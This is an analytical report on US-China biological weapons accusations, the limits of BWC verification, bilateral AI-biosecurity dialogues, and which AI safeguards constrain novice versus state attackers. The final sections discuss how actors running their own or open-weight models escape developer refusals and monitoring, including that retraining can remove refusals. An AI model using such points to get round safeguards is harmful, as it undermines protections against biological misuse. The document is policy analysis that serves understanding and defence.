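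When the 2020 summary came out, Zhao Lijian, the ministry spokesman who later accused the United States of controlling 336 laboratories, said the Americans were "fabricating" issues and "posturing as a judge or referee" (The Dispatch, 2020). His objection to the United States acting as judge has some force, since it clears itself in the same report, but that doesn't show its account of China is wrong. Much of the argument that week was about nuclear tests, and Zhao reaffirmed China's commitment to the treaty banning them (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*).

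Since 2021 China has increasingly replied with accusations of its own. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, China and Russia responded to the American allegations that year by coordinating their diplomacy and countercharges more closely. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, their joint statement that October questioned US compliance with the BWC. None of these replies addresses the two alleged weapons facilities or the research on marine toxins.

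The two governments have had few chances to discuss the details in private. According to the U.S. State Department, they planned an online meeting about the BWC in 2020, but China postponed it for unspecified technical reasons and cancelled a new date in early 2022. At a BWC conference later that year, Chinese diplomats showed interest in American proposals to strengthen the treaty but would not discuss China's biological work in depth.

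US and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 for arms control talks. According to the U.S. State Department, they discussed compliance, and the Americans asked China to stop spreading false claims about US laboratories. The 2025 compliance report mentions no further talks with China about the BWC. This is only the American account, and a Chinese diplomat might say there was little point in attending talks when the United States had already made up its mind.

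### How strong is the public evidence?

Very little of the public case against China can be traced to a source. The department cites no document, witness or publication for its claims about the old weapons program or the research on marine toxins. It says only that it "assesses" something or that China "reportedly" did it. The basic facts about the treaty, including when China joined and that it submits declarations every year, are not in dispute.

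The department's entries on other countries give a little more detail. It refers to open-source reports on Iran's research and cites North Korea's State Academy of Sciences for the country's work on gene editing. For Russia, it points to President Yeltsin's admission and to building work at a named military institute. The entry on China has nothing comparable. It names two cities, which is not enough for an outsider to check what happened there.

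Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for some of this. In 2019 the U.S. State Department wrote that many concerns depend on "highly classified information derived from sensitive sources and methods". Publishing this information would put any informant inside a Chinese military institute in great danger. But the department could use the same wording if its evidence were weak, and readers outside government cannot tell whether it is protecting sources or has a weak case.

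American analysts were right about the source of the Sverdlovsk anthrax but wrong about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003, so the agencies' past record does not show whether they are right about China.

Two independent researchers, Biberman and Wortzel, found no proof of a Chinese biological weapons program in public sources, but neither could rule out a secret one. Small programs are hard to detect, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding either that China has one or that it doesn't.

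The claim that China once had a biological weapons program seems more plausible than any claim that it has one now. Many countries had such programs during the Cold War, and the State Department has been consistent in its view of China's program in recent years. Showing that a program exists today would require evidence that the research has a hostile purpose and that China's leaders approved it, and the department has not publicly claimed to have either.

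The toxin research would be the easiest part to clarify. If the department's concern comes partly from published Chinese papers, it could list them without exposing an informant, and outside toxicologists could judge whether the experiments make sense for medicine or protection. China could also help clarify the research by including it in its next declaration.

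## Can either accusation be checked?

A government that suspects another of breaking the BWC can ask it questions, call a meeting of all the members or complain to the UN Security Council, but it cannot make the other government open a laboratory. China and the United States have never used the treaty's formal procedures against each other, and in practice each could veto a Security Council investigation of itself. Outsiders could check parts of both accusations, but only if the governments concerned let them in.

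### From private talks to the Security Council

The process starts with private talks. Under Article V, members promise to consult one another about any problem with the treaty, but the article does not specify what an accused government must reveal. The United States and China tried to hold such talks between 2020 and 2022. According to the United States, the attempt ended when China cancelled.

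If talks fail, any member can call a consultative meeting, as Russia did in 2022. The accuser can ask questions, but the meeting has no inspectors, and the accused can block any finding because decisions need consensus. Cuba called the only earlier one, in 1997, after claiming that an American plane had dropped crop-eating insects over the island. The members could not reach a definite conclusion at that meeting.

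A member can also complain to the Security Council under Article VI, with whatever evidence it has. Members have promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto one. Russia's 2022 complaint failed for lack of votes. Even a well-supported complaint against China or the United States could fail, because the accused country could veto the investigation.

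The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating alleged chemical or biological attacks. Any UN member can report one, and the Secretary-General can send experts without the Security Council's approval, so the veto doesn't apply. China's State Council Information Office says that China nominates experts and laboratories for this mechanism and has hosted several laboratory exercises. But the mechanism covers only alleged use, so it can't be used to check the American concern about Chinese toxin research or the Chinese charge about Pentagon-funded laboratories, which are both about preparation.

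### What the yearly declarations leave out

BWC members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The forms ask about laboratories, outbreaks, defence programs, vaccine factories and past weapons programs. Each government fills in its own forms and chooses whether to publish them, and nobody checks the answers. By 11 August 2025, 101 of the 189 members had submitted that year's declaration, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). CBW Events adds that most people involved agree the forms contain too little detail to judge whether a country is complying.

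A Chinese military institute that studies marine toxins might not belong on any form unless China counts its work as biological defence. The omission the US State Department complains about could therefore be concealment or just a narrow reading of the forms.

The forms are even less useful for laboratories abroad, because none of them has a question specifically about military work that one country does in another. Russia has proposed a form for such work, which would probably cover the American army and navy laboratories in Thailand, Kenya and Peru. But the United States could argue that a health ministry's laboratory does not become a military activity when the Pentagon buys equipment for it. In that case, the new form would leave out most of the 336 laboratories that Chinese officials talk about.

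### The protocol that failed in 2001

The members once came close to having inspectors. In 1991 they set up an expert group, VEREX, which identified 21 possible verification measures. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001, a draft combined compulsory declarations with visits to declared sites and investigations of suspicious ones, and it would have created an organisation to carry them out.

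On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft, even with changes. The Americans thought it would not catch a government determined to cheat, since illegal work can look lawful or take place at an undeclared site. They also thought inspections would expose American biotechnology companies' trade secrets and sensitive information about the country's biodefence. Because the talks required consensus, they stopped after the American refusal.

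The first objection is serious, because an inspector who sees fermentation tanks in a vaccine factory learns very little. The second made other countries suspicious. Six weeks after Mahley's announcement, The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and, using commercially available parts, a small germ factory. American officials said they did this to understand what an enemy could do. Inspectors would have wanted to see both projects.

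### Convenient positions

China, which had its own objections to the 2001 draft, now calls for a binding protocol "with an effective verification mechanism". Its State Council Information Office says this would give the BWC more authority, and also supports a new global agency for biological arms control. China can point to its record with chemical inspectors, who had made 701 visits by the end of 2024, more than to any other country. But 508 of those visits were to civilian industrial sites, so they are weak evidence of how the army would treat inspectors at a military medical institute.

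China risks little by demanding inspections that the United States can be relied on to refuse. It gets credit with developing countries and may never have to admit inspectors itself. The November 2025 white paper gives some support to the suspicion that this is why China makes the demand. In the paper, the government argues that transparency on nuclear weapons, where secrecy is valuable to China, should be voluntary and that openness about intentions matters most. It asks for binding rules on biology, but the biosecurity section does not specify which sites inspectors could enter.

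The American position is also convenient for the United States, which keeps inspectors out of its own biodefence laboratories while accusing other countries on the basis of intelligence that nobody else can examine.

None of this proves that either government is insincere, since a country could hold either position whether or not it had a weapons program. Each could fairly easily test whether the other means what it says, but neither seems to have tried. The United States could agree to negotiate a protocol and see whether China accepts short-notice visits to military sites, and China could invite foreign toxicologists to one of the institutes that worry the State Department.

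### A system "that everyone can trust"

President Trump appeared to change the American position on 23 September 2025, when he promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), written by a veteran observer of BWC meetings, points out that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that the White House published no plan. Trump also blamed the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", which most listeners would have taken to mean China, and this was a poor way to start building a system that China is supposed to trust.

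A month later, the United States (2025) made the promise in vaguer terms in a statement for the General Assembly's disarmament committee, inviting all countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools". It also said that "some countries and non-state actors" were pursuing biological weapons, so American diplomats were not thinking only of state programs.

The fullest explanation came at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), said that biological weapons programs no longer look as they did in earlier decades. The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, by then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, who had earlier accused the Biden administration of playing down Chinese violations. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains,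 trace the source of an attack and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI.

DiNanno's proposal for strengthening a treaty between states included screening DNA orders, which would work better against terrorists than against governments, since a government can make its own DNA.

The United States did not follow Trump's speech with a working paper on the system for that month's negotiations, and more than a year later there is no public sign that anyone has built it. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, found both enthusiasm and strong scepticism among BWC experts, none of whom thought AI could close the verification gap alone. He still wanted members to take advantage of the American interest. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How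 Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification system that members have not agreed to, but could help them compare and interpret the information they already share.

That more modest use could help with both accusations. Software could search for toxin papers by Chinese military institutes and check whether the same projects appear in China's declarations. It could do the same with Pentagon grants and the recipient countries' declarations. This would reveal omissions but not the reasons for them. The members would also have to agree on who runs the software, because Beijing is unlikely to accept an American model's output as evidence against it. At the Geneva event, a nongovernmental organisation's representative asked how to keep people's confidence in such a system, and the speakers avoided the question.

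Most governments said little about the proposal in public, and China does not seem to have answered it directly. In its white paper, published two months after Trump's speech, China repeated the call for a binding protocol and did not mention AI in the section on biosecurity. It seems to have been politely signaling that it wants inspectors rather than software.

### The Working Group

The actual negotiations take place in a Working Group that BWC members set up in 2022. It too needs consensus, so a single country can block progress. In December 2025, the members' annual meeting broke down on its first day. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records only that members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. According to The Trench, Russia was responsible. CBW Events (2025) reported that about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported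 the Russian position.

By February 2026, delegations clearly agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should create a new group on compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a long argument about whether that group should consider "possible legally-binding measures". Some delegations think verification without legal force is worthless, while others see a use for voluntary measures alongside binding ones. The United States wanted verification to cover only Articles I and II, the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many delegations wanted it to apply more widely, and some of them wanted to include Article X, on peaceful cooperation, which they could use to challenge restrictions on the sale of laboratory equipment.

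The August 2026 session made more progress than its first day suggested. The United States again raised questions about the words "legally-binding", which is hard to reconcile with Trump's promise to enforce the treaty. It also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, which Chinese scientists had helped to write. Russia insisted that members consider existing proposals for new declarations, including its own on overseas military laboratories. But by the Friday, delegates had agreed on the whole section about declarations and almost all of the list of topics for the verification talks. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had accepted 93.5% of the text, formally or informally.

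That figure makes the deal look closer than it was. Delegates accepted each paragraph on the understanding that they would later accept the whole document, so one refusal could undo all of it. They had also put off some of the hardest questions, such as when the new bodies would need consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

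The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and delegates had five days to finish. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged them to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Even if they reach consensus, the review conference would have to approve the new group in 2027, which would then only begin to discuss possible measures. Inspectors are therefore unlikely to visit any laboratory under the BWC for years.

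CBW Events reports that some delegates were already wondering in August whether a different forum might work better. It suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but that treaty bans only use, so it would not help with either accusation.

### Inside a Chinese toxin laboratory

Even if inspectors got into a Chinese military institute and found a marine toxin, they could not tell from that alone whether the work was lawful. They would have to establish why the institute had the toxin and whether it had more than a lawful purpose would require.

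The inspectors would start with the paperwork. A project to develop an antidote or a detector should have left research plans, test results and probably some publications. The inspectors would compare the institute's stock with what those experiments used, and interview the scientists without their superiors in the room. Research on how to spread a toxin would be much harder to explain as defensive, although an army might do some of it to test masks. The inspectors would also need chemical tests, because a purified toxin contains no DNA and the portable DNA sequencers that some experts recommend for inspections would be little help.

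The accusation against China would be much easier to confirm than to disprove. An order to fill munitions would be close to proof of a weapons program, but finding no sign of weapons work in a laboratory could mean either that the research was innocent or that the weapons work was happening elsewhere. The State Department would also have to tell inspectors where to look, and it has not publicly named the institutes that did the research.

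*Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025), written for the International Science Council, argues that dual-use research makes a simple verdict on compliance impossible. It suggests grading countries on a scale instead, using evidence such as laboratory rules and checks on people who buy synthetic DNA. The idea is sensible for countries that lack money or expertise. But most of these measures are directed at accidents and private attackers, so a well-organised government with a secret weapons program could score very well on them.

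The history of Iraq suggests that inspectors can demonstrate a violation before anyone falls ill. Zakaria and Naik also think that only the investigation of an outbreak can do this, but UN inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported far more of the material used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. However, the Security Council forced those inspections on Iraq after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and nobody can force them on China or the United States.

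Accusations about toxins are easier to check because the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers toxins. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, and no country has a veto. In 2024, the United States took its concerns about Chinese toxin research to the organisation that runs these inspections. It could have tested at least part of its suspicion by demanding an inspection, but it did not, and no country ever has. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and China could respond by demanding to see an American laboratory.

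### Inside a laboratory the Pentagon pays for

The Chinese accusation contains two claims, that the Pentagon controls the laboratories and that the laboratories do military work. The first is fairly easy to check. Inspectors would need the contracts, the names of the people who hire the staff and approve the experiments, and a record of who can enter the building. If local officials make these decisions, the claim of "absolute control" is false for that laboratory.

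Checking the second claim would require a list of the projects the Pentagon funds, the laboratory's inventory and any results the Pentagon has asked the host to keep confidential. Ukraine agreed to share copies of dangerous strains with the Pentagon, so a visit to Kyiv could show that the local work was harmless but not what American scientists later did with the strains. Finding that out would require visits to the laboratories in the United States that received them, and the US government has resisted such visits since 2001.

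Inspectors could visit only a sample of the 336 laboratories. Finding nothing wrong at a few would not clear the rest, but it would disprove the broadest version of the claim, that every laboratory is part of one American military system.

Many of these laboratories, unlike the Chinese institutes, belong to third countries. Kazakhstan could invite Chinese scientists to visit a laboratory the Pentagon has supported, though it might need American permission to show them confidential results. China has good relations with several of the host governments and could ask to visit without waiting for a new protocol. Chinese officials have not said whether they have ever asked.

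## Why do the assumed attackers differ, and where do experts agree?

Much of the contrast between Chinese and Western views comes from comparing different kinds of text. On both sides, people who work on treaties write mainly about governments, and people who work on AI models write mainly about the models' users. History and political rivalry explain some of the remaining difference. Chinese and American experts agree that both countries should keep terrorists and criminals from misusing AI and biology, but their joint texts leave out the two governments' accusations against each other.

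### Comparing like with like

The apparent difference between American and Chinese fears depends on which texts are compared. Reading Anthropic's policy alongside Zhao Lijian's press conferences suggests that Americans fear lone terrorists and the Chinese fear the United States. TC260's framework and the State Department's compliance report give the opposite impression, because TC260 warns about terrorists and the State Department about governments. For this reason, the table compares texts of the same kind.

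| Kind of text | Attacker in Chinese texts | Attacker in American texts |
|---|---|---|
| Formal arms control documents | Terrorists, with no hostile state named in the biosecurity sections | Russia and North Korea, with concerns about China and Iran |
| AI safety frameworks | Non-experts, terrorists, and groups of up to hundreds of researchers | Novices and expert teams, with states mainly as thieves |
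| Public accusations by officials | The United States and its laboratories abroad | China, over the pandemic and its treaty record |

The formal documents partly reverse the usual contrast. Even where the State Department's compliance report connects AI with biological weapons, the possible user is the Chinese government.

The AI safety texts are closer to each other, but the Americans again pay slightly more attention to states. For example, Anthropic formerly had a threshold for state weapons programs.

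The familiar contrast, in which China worries about states and the West about individuals, appears mainly in what officials say in public. Chinese spokesmen have suggested that the United States is preparing for biological war, while American accusations about the pandemic have mostly concerned risky research and a possible accident. This difference is real but much smaller than the familiar contrast suggests.

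### The task matters more than the author

A simple explanation is that each group writes about the attacker it has some power to restrain. Diplomats deal with governments, and AI developers deal with users.

If this is right, the same author should name a different attacker when the task changes. The Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu did this at the United Nations in 2025, when he turned from discussing terrorists who misuse AI to governments with autonomous weapons.

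NTI also wrote about both kinds of attacker in 2026. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which NTI worked on with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) in February, is about non-state actors. *Trump-Xi Summit*, which Nathan Paxton wrote for NTI in September, discusses why a government might want a biological weapon. CACDA's part in the February statement suggests that profession alone doesn't determine which attacker experts assume, since an arms control association would otherwise have written about states.

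So a text's purpose predicts which attacker it assumes better than its author's nationality or profession does. This explanation fits more of the evidence than any of the others, but it doesn't explain why an author takes on one task and not another. A Chinese laboratory could ask whether its model would help a state program, but the question may be awkward because the Chinese government is the most obvious state user of a Chinese model. American companies that work with the Pentagon have a similar reason to avoid the question.

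### History and political advantage

History makes people more receptive to the accusations. Because of Japan's Unit 731, Chinese readers are easily persuaded that a foreign army might use germs, while Americans remember the anthrax letters of 2001.

But Chinese texts all share the same national history, so it cannot explain why TC260 writes about terrorists and Zhao writes about the Pentagon. American history also includes more than lone actors, since the Soviet program was a threat for decades. Writers in both countries can draw on examples of both kinds of attacker, and they tend to choose the ones that suit their subject.

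Political advantage better explains when accusations appear. For example, China's claims about laboratories in Ukraine peaked just after Russia's invasion, and the State Department's wording on China has changed several times with no published evidence to explain why. The officials may still have been sincere, since they can exploit a fear they actually hold.

Writing about terrorists can be politically useful too, so leaving states out of a text may be as political as accusing them. A focus on terrorists lets Chinese authors discuss AI safety without accepting American limits on China's technology, and it lets Americans discuss biosecurity without inviting questions about their own biodefence laboratories.

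### Threats at home

Chinese officials might also worry less about lone actors because they think the state has such people under control. Chinese law bars individuals from setting up pathogen laboratories. In a chapter of the March 2026 Tsinghua University report by Lu and colleagues, the military law scholar Li Qiang describes a system in which regulators, companies, industry bodies and the public watch for misuse of AI.

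Li still sounds worried about non-state actors, however. Li defines them broadly, to include companies, universities and nongovernmental organisations, and writes that such actors can hardly ever use advanced AI responsibly. Taken literally, this claim applies even to the companies on which Li's system depends. Most of the company measures Li describes deal with false information, labels on AI-generated content and training data. Li lists the Biosecurity Law among the relevant statutes but gives no example of biological misuse.

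Sun Chenghao's chapter in the same report is about terrorists who use large language models, and its cases come from outside China. Supporters of a branch of Islamic State, for instance, circulated a video with an AI-generated newsreader after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. Sun also cites the British man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Neither case involved biology, and Sun describes terrorists' use of these models so far as scattered and experimental.

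The lack of Chinese cases could mean that controls work, that few people have tried, or that the authorities prefer not to publicise attempts. The Chinese military study group of 2008 saw Uighur and other Muslim groups as the main source of bioterrorism, which is evidence against the idea that Beijing considers its domestic groups harmless. None of these authors compares the abilities of domestic attackers in the two countries, so this explanation remains a guess.

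### What the Tsinghua authors think

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published the report after meetings in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organisation. Tsinghua and Brookings have run a Track II dialogue on AI since October 2019, in which experts talk without representing their governments. The Tsinghua center does research for Chinese ministries, including the Foreign Ministry. Officials have probably heard its views, but the report is not government policy.

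Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, says countries broadly agree that disinformation and cyberattacks are the near-term dangers. They also agree that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse is less likely but would have extreme consequences, and that humans must keep meaningful control of AI. Xiao says they disagree about whether to judge a risk by what an actor intends or by its effects on the whole system.

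Xiao connects this disagreement to a shift in Western policy from "AI safety" to "AI security", citing the British institute's new name and the Trump administration's changes to its American counterpart. The distinction is hard to make in Chinese, where the word *anquan* covers both ideas. Xiao writes the British institute's Chinese name the same way before and after the change, and only the English in brackets shows the difference. Xiao objects that cooperation becomes harder once governments treat AI mainly as a matter of national security, because AI then becomes part of their rivalry.

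So the main disagreement Xiao sees is not about whether the attacker is a state or a terrorist. This suggests that the assumed attackers differ less than they seem to, but the evidence is weak because the whole report is about non-state actors.

Xiao's evidence on biology and chemistry is also largely Western. It includes the *International AI Safety Report*, OpenAI's early tests of GPT-4, and a December 2025 paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 and concluded that the models could give fairly accurate technical guidance on reconstructing a dangerous virus. Xiao acknowledges that the concern rests more on plausible routes to misuse than on actual cases. If Chinese and American experts have learned about the danger from the same studies, their agreement adds little evidence that the danger is real.

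Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at the center, concludes that cooperation between China and the United States is necessary to contain the risk but far from sufficient. Zheng starts with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which binds governments but has also helped keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists. Governments did this by controlling nuclear materials, taking responsibility for their own laboratories and companies, and agreeing that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

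AI is much harder to control in this way because models are cheap, easy to copy and mostly privately owned. If China and the United States were the only countries to tighten their rules, attackers could switch to a model from somewhere else. Zheng therefore wants the two governments to agree on a few red lines, including for biology, and then take them to the United Nations.

Zheng thinks the two countries could cooperate on this because they face the same attackers, the subject is more technical than ideological, and neither would have to limit the other's AI development. The last reason probably matters a great deal to Beijing, which has complained about export controls.

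### The Brookings version

Kyle Chan reaches similar conclusions from the American side in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays that Brookings published from the same dialogue. Chan considers biological weapons a particularly worrying use of AI by non-state actors, and proposes that the two countries agree on common limits for AI models, exchange information about people who have tried to misuse them, and set up a hotline. Common limits would keep an attacker from choosing whichever country's models have weaker safeguards.

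Chan also claims that AI can help unsophisticated groups develop biological weapons "at an expert level". This goes well beyond what the trials with novices have found.

Zheng's essay and one by Qi Haotian of Peking University first appeared in this collection, and the Tsinghua report reprinted both in Chinese, so the two publications are not independent evidence of agreement. Qi is the only one of the four Brookings authors to question the division between states and non-state actors directly. Companies, researchers and individual developers often fall between these categories, and Qi thinks AI design tools become most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak, materials cross borders and practical know-how circulates online. Qi's view of the threat could include someone like Bruce Ivins.

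In the English version, Zheng wants to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous AI capabilities and to "enabling inputs", while in the Chinese version the aim is to restrict the most dangerous uses. The difference may matter because limits on access would look more like the export controls that China opposes, but it may just be the result of editing.

The Tsinghua report also leaves out the essay by Michael O'Hanlon, the collection's other American author. O'Hanlon points out that attempts to verify the BWC have failed and doubts that technical measures will be enough while the major powers use advanced technologies against each other. The essay ends with a call for China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence that both can accept, which a Chinese university would have had obvious reasons not to reprint, even in a report about terrorists.

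### A joint statement without state programs

NTI and CACDA went further than either set of essays by agreeing on a single text. They wrote that recent Track II talks had shown "significant agreement" about the biological risks to both countries, and that governments must stop non-state actors from misusing modern biology.

They made seven requests to the international community. The most concrete is for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and of the customers who place them. NTI and CACDA also want national and international rules against mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, which they agree nobody should ever create. The other requests are broader:

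- make the prevention of misuse by non-state actors a shared priority
- assess new biological risks together, including those from AI
- invest in technical safeguards for AI tools used in biology
- help experts write common standards for overseeing dual-use research
- train the next generation of biosecurity specialists

NTI and CACDA set no deadlines and did not say who would pay. They did not mention state programs or the BWC, and a government could carry out all seven requests and still run a secret weapons program.

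Leaving out the accusations almost certainly made the statement easier to write. A joint text on state programs would have had to address Chinese toxin research and Pentagon-funded laboratories, and specialists on both sides would have had trouble signing it. But the agreement may still be sincere, because an epidemic started by a terrorist could kill people in both countries, whatever their governments have done.

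People can also worry about state programs and still want to cooperate against terrorists. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Jack Goldsmith writes that biological weapons threats have come mainly from states and complains that past treaty violations went unpunished. He nevertheless wants the United States to be willing to exchange intelligence with China about the misuse of open-source AI, because the problem is not confined to any one country. But Goldsmith wrote alone, so he did not need a Chinese co-author to accept his complaints about states.

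The silence leaves a risk unaddressed. Paxton argues in an article for NTI that competition over AI could change what China believes about American biological weapons. American politicians and executives talk of keeping China out of a technology that some of them think could end humanity. Chinese leaders might take this as a threat and begin to suspect American intentions in biology too, despite reassurances. Paxton relies on a general theory of how rivals misread each other and gives no evidence from China that this is happening. But the idea is plausible, because similar fears helped the Soviet program to grow. Agreement about terrorists would not reduce this suspicion.

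In a crisis, a government could also mistake one kind of attacker for the other. Chan warns that a non-state group could disguise an attack on one country to look as if it came from another, and Lu Chuanying makes a similar point in the Tsinghua report. The existing accusations would make such a deception more convincing, because each government already suspects the other.

### The Tianjin guidelines

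Governments have disagreed even over the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which contain no accusations. The guidelines grew out of a model code of conduct for scientists that China and Pakistan had proposed to BWC members. Researchers at Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States then worked on it with the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. In July 2021 they published ten principles on matters such as ethics, training, research oversight and care in publishing results.

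The principles, which an American university helped write, cover the conduct of scientists and their institutions, so they avoid the question of which governments have weapons. China wanted BWC members to formally endorse them, but in August 2026 American diplomats in Geneva proposed deleting the sentence about them from the Working Group's draft report.

The other delegations argued over a verb, according to CBW Events. China pointed out that an earlier draft had used "endorse" and said "acknowledge" was the strongest wording it could accept. Iran suggested the weaker "take note", while Russia called itself "tangentially opposed" to the American position. CBW Events reported no decision on the sentence.

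It is unclear why the United States objected. It may not have wanted to give China credit for a document named after a Chinese city. But the US delegation also held out that week on how to fund cooperation and choose scientific experts, though most or all of the others who spoke disagreed with it, so its objection may have had little to do with China. Diplomats can still block a text that scientists in both countries accept, even if it contains no accusation.

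### Official talks in 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these produced no concrete results and lapsed. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI and trade in New York on 20 September, according to The Korea Times (2026).

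Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A day later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

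Biology does not seem to be a separate topic in these talks, and Xinhua's short announcement does not mention it. Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods for testing AI models and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Biology could come up under testing, since American developers routinely check whether their models could help with biological weapons. The incident channel would be less useful in an outbreak, because at first nobody would know whether AI had played a part.

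Unofficial talks have been more explicit. In *From Geneva*, a July 2026 podcast, Hass and Edelman drew on seven years of Track II meetings to discuss shared Chinese and American concern about the biological risks of AI. Experts in those meetings seem to have taken up the subject well before their governments did.

Governments can nevertheless agree on limits to their own conduct. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither leader had to admit wrongdoing to make that promise. A similar promise on biological weapons would be harder to make, because both countries already made it when they joined the BWC and each now doubts that the other has kept it.

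## Which safeguards work against which attacker?

The safeguards on a public chatbot can hinder a novice but hardly affect a government that trains its own models. Threats of retaliation can deter a government but do little to stop someone who can't be identified or who expects to die. Disease detection, vaccines and hospital preparation help against both kinds of attacker because they limit the harm from an outbreak, whoever started it.

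The table compares two attackers. One is a novice who works alone with a public chatbot, and the other is a state laboratory with its own biologists, computers and AI model. The ratings are judgements based on how each measure works, since nobody can test the measures on real attackers.

| Measure | Effect on the novice | Effect on the state laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and usage monitoring | Large, if the blocks work | Almost none |
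| Vetted access for researchers | Large | Almost none |
| Removal of hazardous training data | Moderate | Almost none |
| Protection of model weights | Indirect, by keeping a stolen model from spreading | Small if its own models are good, larger if they are not |
| Limits on open-weight release | Moderate | Almost none |
| Screening of DNA orders | Large where suppliers screen | Small |
| Detection, vaccines and hospital care | Fewer deaths | Fewer deaths, and less reason to attack |
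| Deterrence | Small | Often large |

### Safeguards that the developer runs

Refusals and monitoring work only because the developer runs the model. A government with its own model decides what the model will answer, and no outside company sees the questions.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests showed that even against novices, protection varies greatly between chatbots. And when a chatbot blocks a request, nobody else is warned unless the developer passes the information on. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe plans at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects, for relaying signs of misuse to the police. They consider this an increasingly crucial addition to refusals and access controls. An odd question proves very little by itself, but combined with a suspicious DNA order from the same person, it might justify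 an investigation.

Vetted access lets a developer keep its public chatbot strict without cutting off vaccine scientists. A novice with no institution or publications would have trouble qualifying, while a state laboratory with its own model has no need to apply. A qualified person with bad intentions is harder to screen out, since someone like Bruce Ivins would probably have passed any check of credentials.

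Developers can also remove hazardous biology from the training data, so that the model learns less of it. Unlike a filter on conversations, this safeguard stays with the model if someone downloads or steals it. But it can make the model less useful for medical research, and it doesn't constrain a government that trains its own model on data it chooses.

Protecting model weights is the only one of these measures aimed largely at governments. A country that already has leading models would gain little biological help from stealing another. Other countries could gain much more, though their advantage would last only until someone published an open-weight model of similar ability.

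### Groups with open-weight models

A group that runs a capable open-weight model on its own computers has some of a state's independence from AI companies. The developer can't monitor how the group uses the model, restrict access to vetted users, or take the model back. Retraining may also remove the model's refusals.

In the Tsinghua thesis on describing attackers, Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. The gap in biology may be smaller. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risk, but went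 ahead.

If open-weight models trail the leading ones by no more than a year, they now match those used in the Cambridge laboratory trial. A group can probably get similar help in private, though in the trial that help was not enough for most beginners. A group with trained biologists might gain more. Either group would still have to buy materials, find somewhere to work and keep its members quiet, which gives suppliers and the police chances to notice.

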